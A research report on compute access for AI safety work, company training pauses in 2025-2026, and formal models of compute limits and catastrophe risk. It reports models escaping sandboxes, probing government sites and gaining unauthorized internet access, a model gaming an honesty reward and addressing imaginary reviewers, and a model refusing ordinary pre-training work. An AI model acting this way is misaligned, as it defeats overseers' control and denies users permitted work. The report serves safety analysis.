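The main American programme for AI researchers is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which allocates computing time and other resources that public agencies and private partners contribute. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, according to Bruch (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that this money is for running and coordinating the service and may not be spent on research or new machines. The chips have to come from elsewhere, including NSF's more than 25 private partners.

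ACCESS, an older NSF programme, offers time on shared academic machines. Small requests get quick approval and large ones go through competitive review. The NSF award that funds it ends in 2027. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities accounted for about 71 per cent of users of these national resources and three-quarters of the computing time. In August 2026, NSF also announced $100 million for state and regional AI hubs, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute every day and a half in the second quarter of that year.

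Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the H100 generation. That is about a seventh of what Anthropic's safety work appears to use, and researchers from many fields share the machine. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside alignment research, opened in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon.

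Elsewhere in Europe, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, gives researchers time on public machines. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues reported that Swiss universities would soon have 10,000 H100s to share. These machines are large enough for serious safety experiments, but alignment researchers compete for time on them with climate scientists, biologists and other researchers. Clusters reserved for safety are much smaller. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened one in 2023 with 256 A100s, enough to give 64 people four GPUs each.

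Companies mostly donate the use of their models rather than chips. They do this voluntarily, though some proposals would require them to give outsiders compute. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics models or compute, including credits from OpenAI and Anthropic and allocations from NAIRR. Six didn't state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Anthropic has announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for scientific research groups, but that figure doesn't show how many people can use them. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university whether its rules allowed students to use it. Eighteen days later, the university had sent only an automatic ticket. This is one case at one university, but it shows how an award can go unused while the provider counts it as access.

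The type of support researchers receive may also influence which models they use and how they use them. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged industry credits were more likely to rely on closed models. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and to modify or build on a model. The study can't show that the type of support caused the difference, since researchers who want to study a closed model have good reason to apply for credits. But credits that only pay for a model's answers are of little use to a safety researcher who needs to change its weights.

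### Which questions outsiders can study

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) gives the broadest estimate of how much safety research depends on frontier models. Its author used GPT-5.6 Sol to score 477 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. For 64.4 per cent of them, researchers established the main result with no model or with models well behind the frontier. Another 32.9 per cent benefited from stronger models but didn't strictly need a frontier model. Only 13, or 2.7 per cent, strictly needed one, and nine of those involved a frontier company.

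In one study of AI agents under pressure, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 used blackmail in 79 per cent of trials of the main scenario. Anyone with enough GPUs to run that model can look inside it for the cause. By contrast, OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers, used o1 before the company had released it.

Dependence on frontier models varies by field. All 43 works of theory could be done without a frontier model, as could 86.5 per cent of interpretability papers. The share that needed one was highest in research on controlling and monitoring AI, at 8.9 per cent. A plan for supervising an untrustworthy model is hard to test on a model too weak to evade the supervision.

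The 2.7 per cent probably understates the value of frontier access, because researchers without it publish work that doesn't need it, and the count leaves out unpublished work inside companies. Among the most-cited quarter of works, the share rises to 7.3 per cent. The scores are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with five, although the other five were off by only one level.

| Question | What a researcher needs | Would more chips help? |
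|---|---|---|
| Can retraining remove a fault from a model? | Open weights | Yes |
| Can an interpretability tool find a hidden motive? | Open weights, or a model with a planted motive | Yes, especially for large models |
| How does a public frontier model behave in a given situation? | Paid access and generous rate limits | Little; credits would |
| What happens inside a frontier model when it suspects a test? | Its weights or internal activity | No |
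| Which stage of a company's training caused a behaviour? | Checkpoints, training data and methods | Not without these |
| How risky is a model that a company uses only internally? | Access inside the company | No |

For the last three questions, the company decides what outsiders can learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found in January that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, a model's reasoning or its internal activity. A few have since seen the reasoning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside access as access to the model, information about it and time, none of which a larger GPU allocation provides.

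Developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so outside researchers can't afford to study its training by repeating it. They can afford smaller training runs, which can show how a fault might arise but not whether it arose that way in a company's model.

Safeguards can block outside research too. In the comments on *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post, one researcher reports that cyber safeguards had become a huge problem for work on controlling AI. Another found that Claude Fable refused requests involving pre-training, even for toy models, while a third had used it on small models for about two million tokens without trouble. The post argues that philanthropists could cover rising prices if companies offered outsiders their best internal models without a markup, but it is less optimistic about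 outsiders getting permission.

### The people surveys miss

Hao and colleagues surveyed only people whose papers were already public, so they missed anyone who gave up for lack of GPUs or never started. The conferences' own records have a similar gap, because only one of the eight releases its rejected papers. The survey by Khandelwal and colleagues may instead overstate the shortage, since academics who are annoyed about their cluster have more reason to answer questions about it.

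Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. An earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers more often named talent than compute as what limited their choice of projects. In an interview with AIhub, CSET researchers said this might be because academics without much compute had already moved into subfields that need little of it. These academics can truthfully report no shortage even if they would have pursued different questions with more chips.

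A shortage of compute can hold people back before they begin a research career. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) describes students who learn machine learning as formulas because their universities have too few GPUs for practical work. One junior developer later missed a deadline at work because they lacked experience with GPUs. A survey of established researchers in rich countries would miss most of these people.

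Compute programmes could fill part of the gap by surveying the applicants they reject and asking what became of each project. Lavinda proposes that they also record how many awards researchers use and how long the first use takes. For safety research, the most useful extra question would be what applicants would do with ten times as many chips, and what they would do instead with access to a frontier model's weights.

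## Cases in which training or release was held back

When a company postpones a release or stops a training run, it usually gives up revenue or part of its lead over rivals. That loss makes the decision better evidence of what limits the company than a statement of its priorities, though the company's explanation may be incomplete. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly in 2026.

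### A release that waited for chips

OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to subscribers on both its $20 and $200 monthly plans, but only the $200 subscribers got it at launch. Sam Altman explained on X that the model was very large and expensive, and that the company was "out of GPUs". OpenAI began giving the $20 subscribers access about a week later, when it expected tens of thousands more GPUs. At the end of March, after a new image generator attracted a surge of users, Altman warned that capacity problems would delay other releases too.

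OpenAI also charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API that July.

Altman's explanation had nothing to do with safety. The delay probably did little to improve safety, because the model was already in public use and the new chips went to customers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in the spring of 2026, though its main reason is unclear. The model was very good at hacking, which is reason enough to limit access. But Anthropic was also so short of compute that in May it agreed to rent a data centre from a competitor's owner. Both problems eased at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

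The next releases are better evidence of why Anthropic limited access. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards, for a limited group. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the June release as a safer version of Mythos, and quotes an Anthropic product manager who called the company "deliberately more conservative" with it. If chips had been the main limit, Anthropic would have had little reason to offer Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a few. The risk of misuse therefore explains the limits on Mythos 5 fairly well, though capacity may have played some part in those on Mythos Preview.

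Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both new models because the US Department of Commerce had imposed export controls on them, according to a notice written for Claude that Willison (2026) reproduced. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after suspending it. Neither a chip shortage nor the company's own safety judgement caused the interruption.

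### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then checked the remaining jobs one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

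OpenAI was also cautious because it had concluded on 7 August that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. It slowed the release and required its strictest security for all work with the model. OpenAI had chips for this work but too few environments that were isolated enough, so many Astra jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them to one.

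During OpenAI's pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and Fortune (2026) notes that other research and customer products did too. The company moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first, which, unusually, gave safety researchers priority over capability researchers. It didn't publish how many chips they got.

OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Outside experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. On average, OpenAI spent that much on cloud compute every two to eight hours in 2025. The larger costs were presumably engineers' time and postponed training, for which there are no public figures.

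Some of the extra compute use will continue. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used for the inference it monitors. In reinforcement learning, a fixed pool of busy chips would then produce about 17 per cent fewer attempts (1/1.2 is about 0.83). Solving a security problem this way therefore makes a company's chip shortage slightly worse.

The delay to Astra itself was fairly short. Altman had said the pause would mainly affect later releases, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. In early September OpenAI began rolling out the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated critical for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). That was about a month after the company had slowed the release, but outsiders can't calculate the delay without the original launch date.

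OpenAI paused training again in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause more directly to a research model that had used a configuration error that month to get limited internet access. Both could have contributed.

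This pause lasted less than a week. OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, the company fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers then published a record of the flaw and released corrected versions, so outsiders can confirm that at least part of the security work was real. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

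### Anthropic's repairs to its training

Anthropic had several smaller interruptions in 2026, most of which it disclosed only afterwards. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code and had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the tasks and resumed training. The size of the run is not public, but at the GPU prices used earlier, three days on 100,000 chips would cost $11 million to $22 million.

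In April Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring programs from which a model learns. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards the model could earn by cheating; more chips would have let it train faster on these faulty environments.

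Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

After the incidents in July, the company stopped running unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed manual review or a newer version of the classifier. As at OpenAI, the work was held up more by a lack of safe conditions than by a lack of chips.

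Anthropic's public position in August was less cautious than its practice. On 14 August it published a 186-page risk report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's view was that it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Some of its training was probably paused at the time, but Anthropic didn't announce this until two and a half weeks later. It told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

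### The pre-training run that moved to January

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. The delay, of at least six weeks, is meant to improve the security of the company's model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused it. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is too slow.

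Anthropic postponed the start of training, though some headlines described this as a pause in releasing a model. Customers will therefore feel the effect only months later. Anthropic kept all its existing models on sale.

The announcement also covered two other delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. The quoted passage doesn't name the models or give dates. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either ended before then or applied to later models.

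In June, when a classifier was weak, Anthropic had instead released Fable 5 on time and blocked nearly all biology questions. By the autumn it was willing to delay a release for everyone, which loses more revenue but avoids giving biologists a model that refuses to help them.

The pre-training delay also frees people for safety work. In the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They come mainly from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, and many would have been hard to spare during a large run. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that safety work is shorter of skilled staff than of chips. If so, this transfer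 may matter more than the six-week delay itself.

Much less is known about what happened to the chips. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", and it can also use the freed capacity to serve customers. The amount of capacity involved can be roughly estimated. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research compute spending, and research and other internal uses take perhaps 60 to 73 per cent of Anthropic's total. A final run would therefore take about 6 to 17 per cent of the company's compute spending.

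At the rate of the second quarter of 2026, that share is $155 million to $435 million over six weeks. Anthropic's safety work appears to use $90 million to $115 million of compute over the same period. If all the freed chips went to safety researchers, they would have at least twice their usual compute, and possibly five times as much. The estimate is crude, partly because Denain and Wu studied other companies and partly because a final run takes a larger share while it is under way than it does on average. But even a modest delay could change what safety teams can do, if the company gives them the chips.

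### How much a six-week delay gives up

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months. Anthropic is therefore risking about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and an eighth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies. The actual loss is less than six weeks of progress because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

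METR had found a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay now loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. The faster pace also makes delay more necessary, because there are more new abilities to test each month.

Anthropic's October share filing makes the decision look more surprising, because Mowshowitz had read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. Five weeks later, the company slowed down alone. This is consistent with Mowshowitz's reading if Anthropic thinks it can slow down alone for six weeks but not for six months. An extension in January, with rivals still training, would be much stronger evidence against that reading.

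The circumstances were also unusually favourable. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. Demand for its models was high, so it could sell any capacity it didn't need for training. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Investors may have liked the delay, but the price could also have moved because of rumours that weekend, described by Nolan, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A company with falling revenue and fixed payments for chips would find the same delay much harder.

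### The critics and the companies' case

Many critics, including the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think the delay is too small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the standard Anthropic wants others to match is "woefully inadequate". If so, a company that races ahead to set an example speeds up its rivals without making the result safe.

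Others object to delays that depend on each company's goodwill. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and better use of the extra time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Gizmodo (2026) accuses the leading companies of claiming to support a coordinated slowdown while continuing to train and deploy new models.

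A third group doubts the companies' motives. When OpenAI announced its August pause, some commenters called it marketing. One wondered whether a safety pause might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly, which outsiders could hardly distinguish from a real one. OpenAI's losses were also growing. 刘 reports that its revenue grew by 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic announced its delay soon after more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices and a coalition publicly declared the company unsafe.

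Self-interest is easy to suspect in these cases but hard to measure. OpenAI needed better results for its investors, which could have been a reason to disguise a failed run but was also a reason not to stop a successful one. A company can also improve its reputation by delaying for good reasons. Mowshowitz similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real short-term disadvantage to itself, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances.

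Amodei (2026) defends the overall strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company at the frontier can change what the others do by competing with them for staff and customers. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei also argues that a complete stop would be neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

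Some precedent supports the claim that Anthropic accepts commercial losses. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Showing that such examples change other companies' behaviour is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer of 2026, but each had just had serious incidents. More than 1,100 employees of the leading companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development, and some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses.

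Some employees think the remaining danger is greater than the announcements suggest. In August a source told Axios that researchers had "a lot of real concern" internally (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These people know the models far better than outsiders do, but they spoke anonymously, and nobody has published how many of their colleagues disagree. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from misuse but doesn't prevent the model from escaping a sandbox or speeding up capability research.

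### Which constraint held each case back

| Case | Length | Reason the company gave | Most likely constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude, release | About six months | Unsure how safe it was | Knowledge of the model |
| GPT-4.5, access for $20 subscribers | About a week | Too few GPUs | Chips |
| Mythos Preview, three days of training | Three days repeated | Signs of cheating | The model's behaviour |
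| Mythos Preview, general access | Until a safer version in June | Hacking ability | Risk of misuse, possibly chips |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, all access | 19 days | Export controls | Government order |
| Anthropic's higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Monitoring and sandboxes | Secure environments |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Security, monitoring and alignment | Secure environments |
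| GPT-6 Astra, release | Unknown | Hacking ability | Security and risk of misuse |
| OpenAI's training, September | Less than a week | Internet access through an error | Secure environments |
| Anthropic's new models, general release | Unknown | Classifiers not good enough | Safeguards |
| Anthropic's next model, pre-training | At least six weeks | Weight security and alignment | Security, alignment and staff |

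GPT-4.5 is the only case in which chips were clearly the main limit. Infrastructure still mattered in several of the others, because the companies couldn't yet run a dangerous model safely on the clusters they had. More chips of the same kind would not have shortened those pauses. The companies needed engineers to isolate jobs, close network connections and build monitors, and some of that work would have been easier before the clusters were in use.

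The last row is the least certain. No incident forced Anthropic to stop, so the constraint was a standard it set for itself. It could have started in November with the security it had, as it did with earlier models.

### Why these cases don't show how often safety loses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both now delayed something important for safety reasons, but those cases don't show how often they refuse to. The number of delays a company announces in a year depends on how often its safety staff ask for more time, what share of those requests managers grant, and what share of the resulting delays the company makes public. Eight announced delays, for example, could mean that managers granted 40 per cent of 20 requests or 4 per cent of 200, if the company announced every delay. If it announced only half of them, the shares would be 80 and 8 per cent.

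Companies also choose when to announce a delay. Anthropic disclosed the three discarded days of training about six months later, in a post about how it was improving safety. A manager who turns down a request for two more weeks of testing has no reason to publish that decision. Refusals have mostly become public when staff spoke to journalists, as they did about OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025 and the superalignment team's requests for GPUs. Because delays and refusals become known in different ways, counting the published examples of each wouldn't compare them fairly.

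Safety can also lose time without anyone refusing a request, as in an example from Anthropic's account of its own training. By spring 2026 the company was creating reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them, and flawed ones got into training. Even after the April freeze, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so bad environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

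Most planned release dates are secret as well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model that was more capable than Mythos 5 and still unreleased in August. Without knowing the planned release date, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was holding the model back, was still finishing it or never meant to sell it. Embedded evaluators could look up the original schedules and refused requests if companies write them down.

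## What formal models say about compute limits and safety

When a company postpones a training run, outsiders learn that it was willing to wait, but not how much the wait reduced the danger. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate this with mathematical models. Some study whether slower compute growth would slow AI progress and so give safety researchers more time. Others study whether a company that wants to do more safety work should take chips from customers or from capability researchers.

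### When the spare chips run out

A frontier developer that runs short of compute can still outbid other users for theirs, but Epoch AI warns that OpenAI and Anthropic could take up most of this capacity within several years. After that, Epoch AI estimates, the industry would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year for the leaders to keep quadrupling their compute annually, even allowing for better chips. That spending was heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030 if it doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

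Epoch AI expects growth to slow rather than stop. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would grow for years, and companies can train new models with the compute they already have. The date of the slowdown is uncertain, and if four or five developers expanded as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic, they would use up the spare compute sooner.

### From slower compute to slower progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much such a slowdown would delay more capable models. They measure capability by METR's time horizon for software tasks, with a required success rate of 50 per cent. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two equations:

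*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, *A*. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, *E*. They improve more slowly as good ideas get harder to find, which β represents. If compute for training and for experiments grow together, then over time

growth of *Y* = *g* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research and development compute,

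where *g* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent. Whitfill and colleagues put *g* at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95, so the multiplier is roughly 0.9. Because they expect the multiplier to stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

They tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The predicted straight-line relationship fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

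The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. If the required success rate is 80 per cent, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are also diminishing, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

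The model's weakest assumption is that only compute limits the improvement of algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But the equation leaves out research done by AI, whose share has grown quickly since they wrote. In autumn 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. That would fit the paper's model only if the growth rate of Anthropic's compute had roughly doubled too. Claude's growing role in the company's research is at least as plausible an explanation. The forecast dates therefore deserve less weight than the general point that a lasting compute slowdown could delay capability gains by years if research by AI can't make up for it.

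### Whether research labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well they could. They combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort:

effort = [γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose AI makes research labour ten times as plentiful while compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weight (γ = ½). If σ is 2.58, research effort rises 4.6-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold and can never more than double, however much labour the company adds. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all.

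Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which implies that labour and compute replace each other easily. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier model, and frontier models have grown. When they instead count the near-frontier experiments a company can afford, they get −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

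The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. A constant error in that ratio does no harm, but a change in the ratio could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio may well have changed, since Denain and Wu found that final training runs were a minority of recent research and development compute.

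Other models differ mainly in what they leave out. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* holds compute constant and lets AI research labour grow as software improves, so progress can speed up without new chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's work but does not model shortages of compute for training and experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for shortages of labour and of compute for experiments, inference and training, any of which could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

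Past data may also understate how much software progress depends on chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that algorithms improved while compute was growing rapidly, and that some improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, give large gains only with a lot of training compute. With a fixed stock of chips, research would therefore improve algorithms less than the historical record suggests. The paper also lists ways around a shortage, such as predicting large-scale results from small experiments and choosing methods that need less compute.

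If these workarounds succeed, a chip shortage will give safety researchers little extra time. If they fail, the delay could be long, but the shortage might also limit automated safety research.

### Gan's model of one company

Gan takes the next step and models danger as well as capability. The model starts when AI can do all software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. Both figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The company's compute, *K*, doubles every six months, and the rest of the model works as follows:

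- *Use of compute.* At full speed, capability research gets 50 per cent of the chips, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent.
- *Capability.* An index *F* rises from 0 to 1 at a pace of φ(*F*) × √(*xK*), where *x* is capability research's share of compute. The factor φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster.
- *Safety knowledge.* With a 5 per cent share, each month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Half of this progress needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so raising the share from 5 to 20 per cent makes safety research 50 per cent faster.
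- *Danger.* The monthly hazard is [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*), where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term is the danger of having a model of that ability in use, which adds up with time. The second is the danger of creating a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. If the hazard adds up to *H* over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

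Suppose the company halves capability research's share, from 50 to 25 per cent. Research slows to 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of its former pace at any given date and capability. Research capacity at a fixed share doubles every 12 months, so the full-speed company accumulates 2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.83 units of it by the end. The slower company finishes when

0.71 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which gives *t* = 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays the end by only 4.1 months. If compute were not growing, an 18-month path would take 7.5 months longer.

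Gan's equations can also separate the effect of extra time from that of extra chips. If the company halves capability research but safety's share stays at 5 per cent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 66 per cent. If capability research continues at full speed but safety gets a quarter of the company's compute from the share used to serve customers, the probability falls to about 41 per cent. If that quarter comes from capability research instead, safety gains both time and compute, and the probability falls to about 29 per cent. In this model, extra chips for safety reduce the risk considerably more than the delay does.

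### Shortages, pauses and chips that pile up

The same equations can represent a general chip shortage. If the company's compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, with the same percentage shares, the period would last about 22.5 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to about 71 per cent. Halving the research share reduces the probability more, although the delay is slightly shorter. Slower compute growth has its largest effect late in the period, when each extra month is another with very dangerous models in use.

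Gan may overstate even this small benefit by assuming that safety progress depends on safety research's share of chips, not on how many it has. In the model, a shortage therefore slows capability research but not safety research. The assumption is reasonable for work limited mainly by people and ideas, but much less so for tests of rare behaviour or automated safety experiments, which need a certain number of chips.

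The overhang objection to a deliberate pause is that new chips keep arriving while capability research has stopped, so a company has more compute when it starts again. The AI Futures Project compares this unused compute to "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement broke down. Companies could also stockpile training data during a pause, and their researchers could find ways to run models more efficiently.

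Under Gan's equations, after a 12-month pause at the start, the company would have four times as much compute and could do research twice as fast at any given level of capability. If it then returned to a 50 per cent research share, it would finish at about month 23, only five months later than without the pause. It would go from the first milestone to the last in 11 months instead of 18. A six-week pause would delay the end by about 17 days.

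The company can avoid this by restarting with a smaller research share. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that after a one-year pause it would need only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow the original path exactly 12 months late. It could use the rest for safety research or customers. But someone would have to make sure it kept to the smaller share while rivals might be using all their chips.

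An overhang is not necessarily harmful in Gan's model, because the company spends less time at each dangerous level. People who worry about overhangs would object that the model includes no extra penalty for speed itself. They fear that a sudden jump in ability would leave no time to notice problems or change course.

A chip shortage doesn't create an overhang, because no unused chips accumulate. A power shortage could create one if companies kept buying chips and stored them until they had the power to run them.

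The time at which a pause happens also matters. Gan works out the value of a short pause, in total hazard avoided per month, as

*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is all the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of waiting a month with the current model. The formula assumes that, after the pause, the company follows the path it would have taken without one. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces total hazard by about 0.117. If the pause also moves chips from capability research to safety research, the reduction is 0.255. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 a pause that doesn't move chips increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is less future hazard left to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs exposure to the current model's hazard.

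### Who should give up the chips

Gan mainly asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. To compare the two, Gan limits how much service customers can lose. The baseline limit is 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate. Services grow with the square root of customers' compute and also improve with the model, so each chip taken from customers reduces their services by more than the last.

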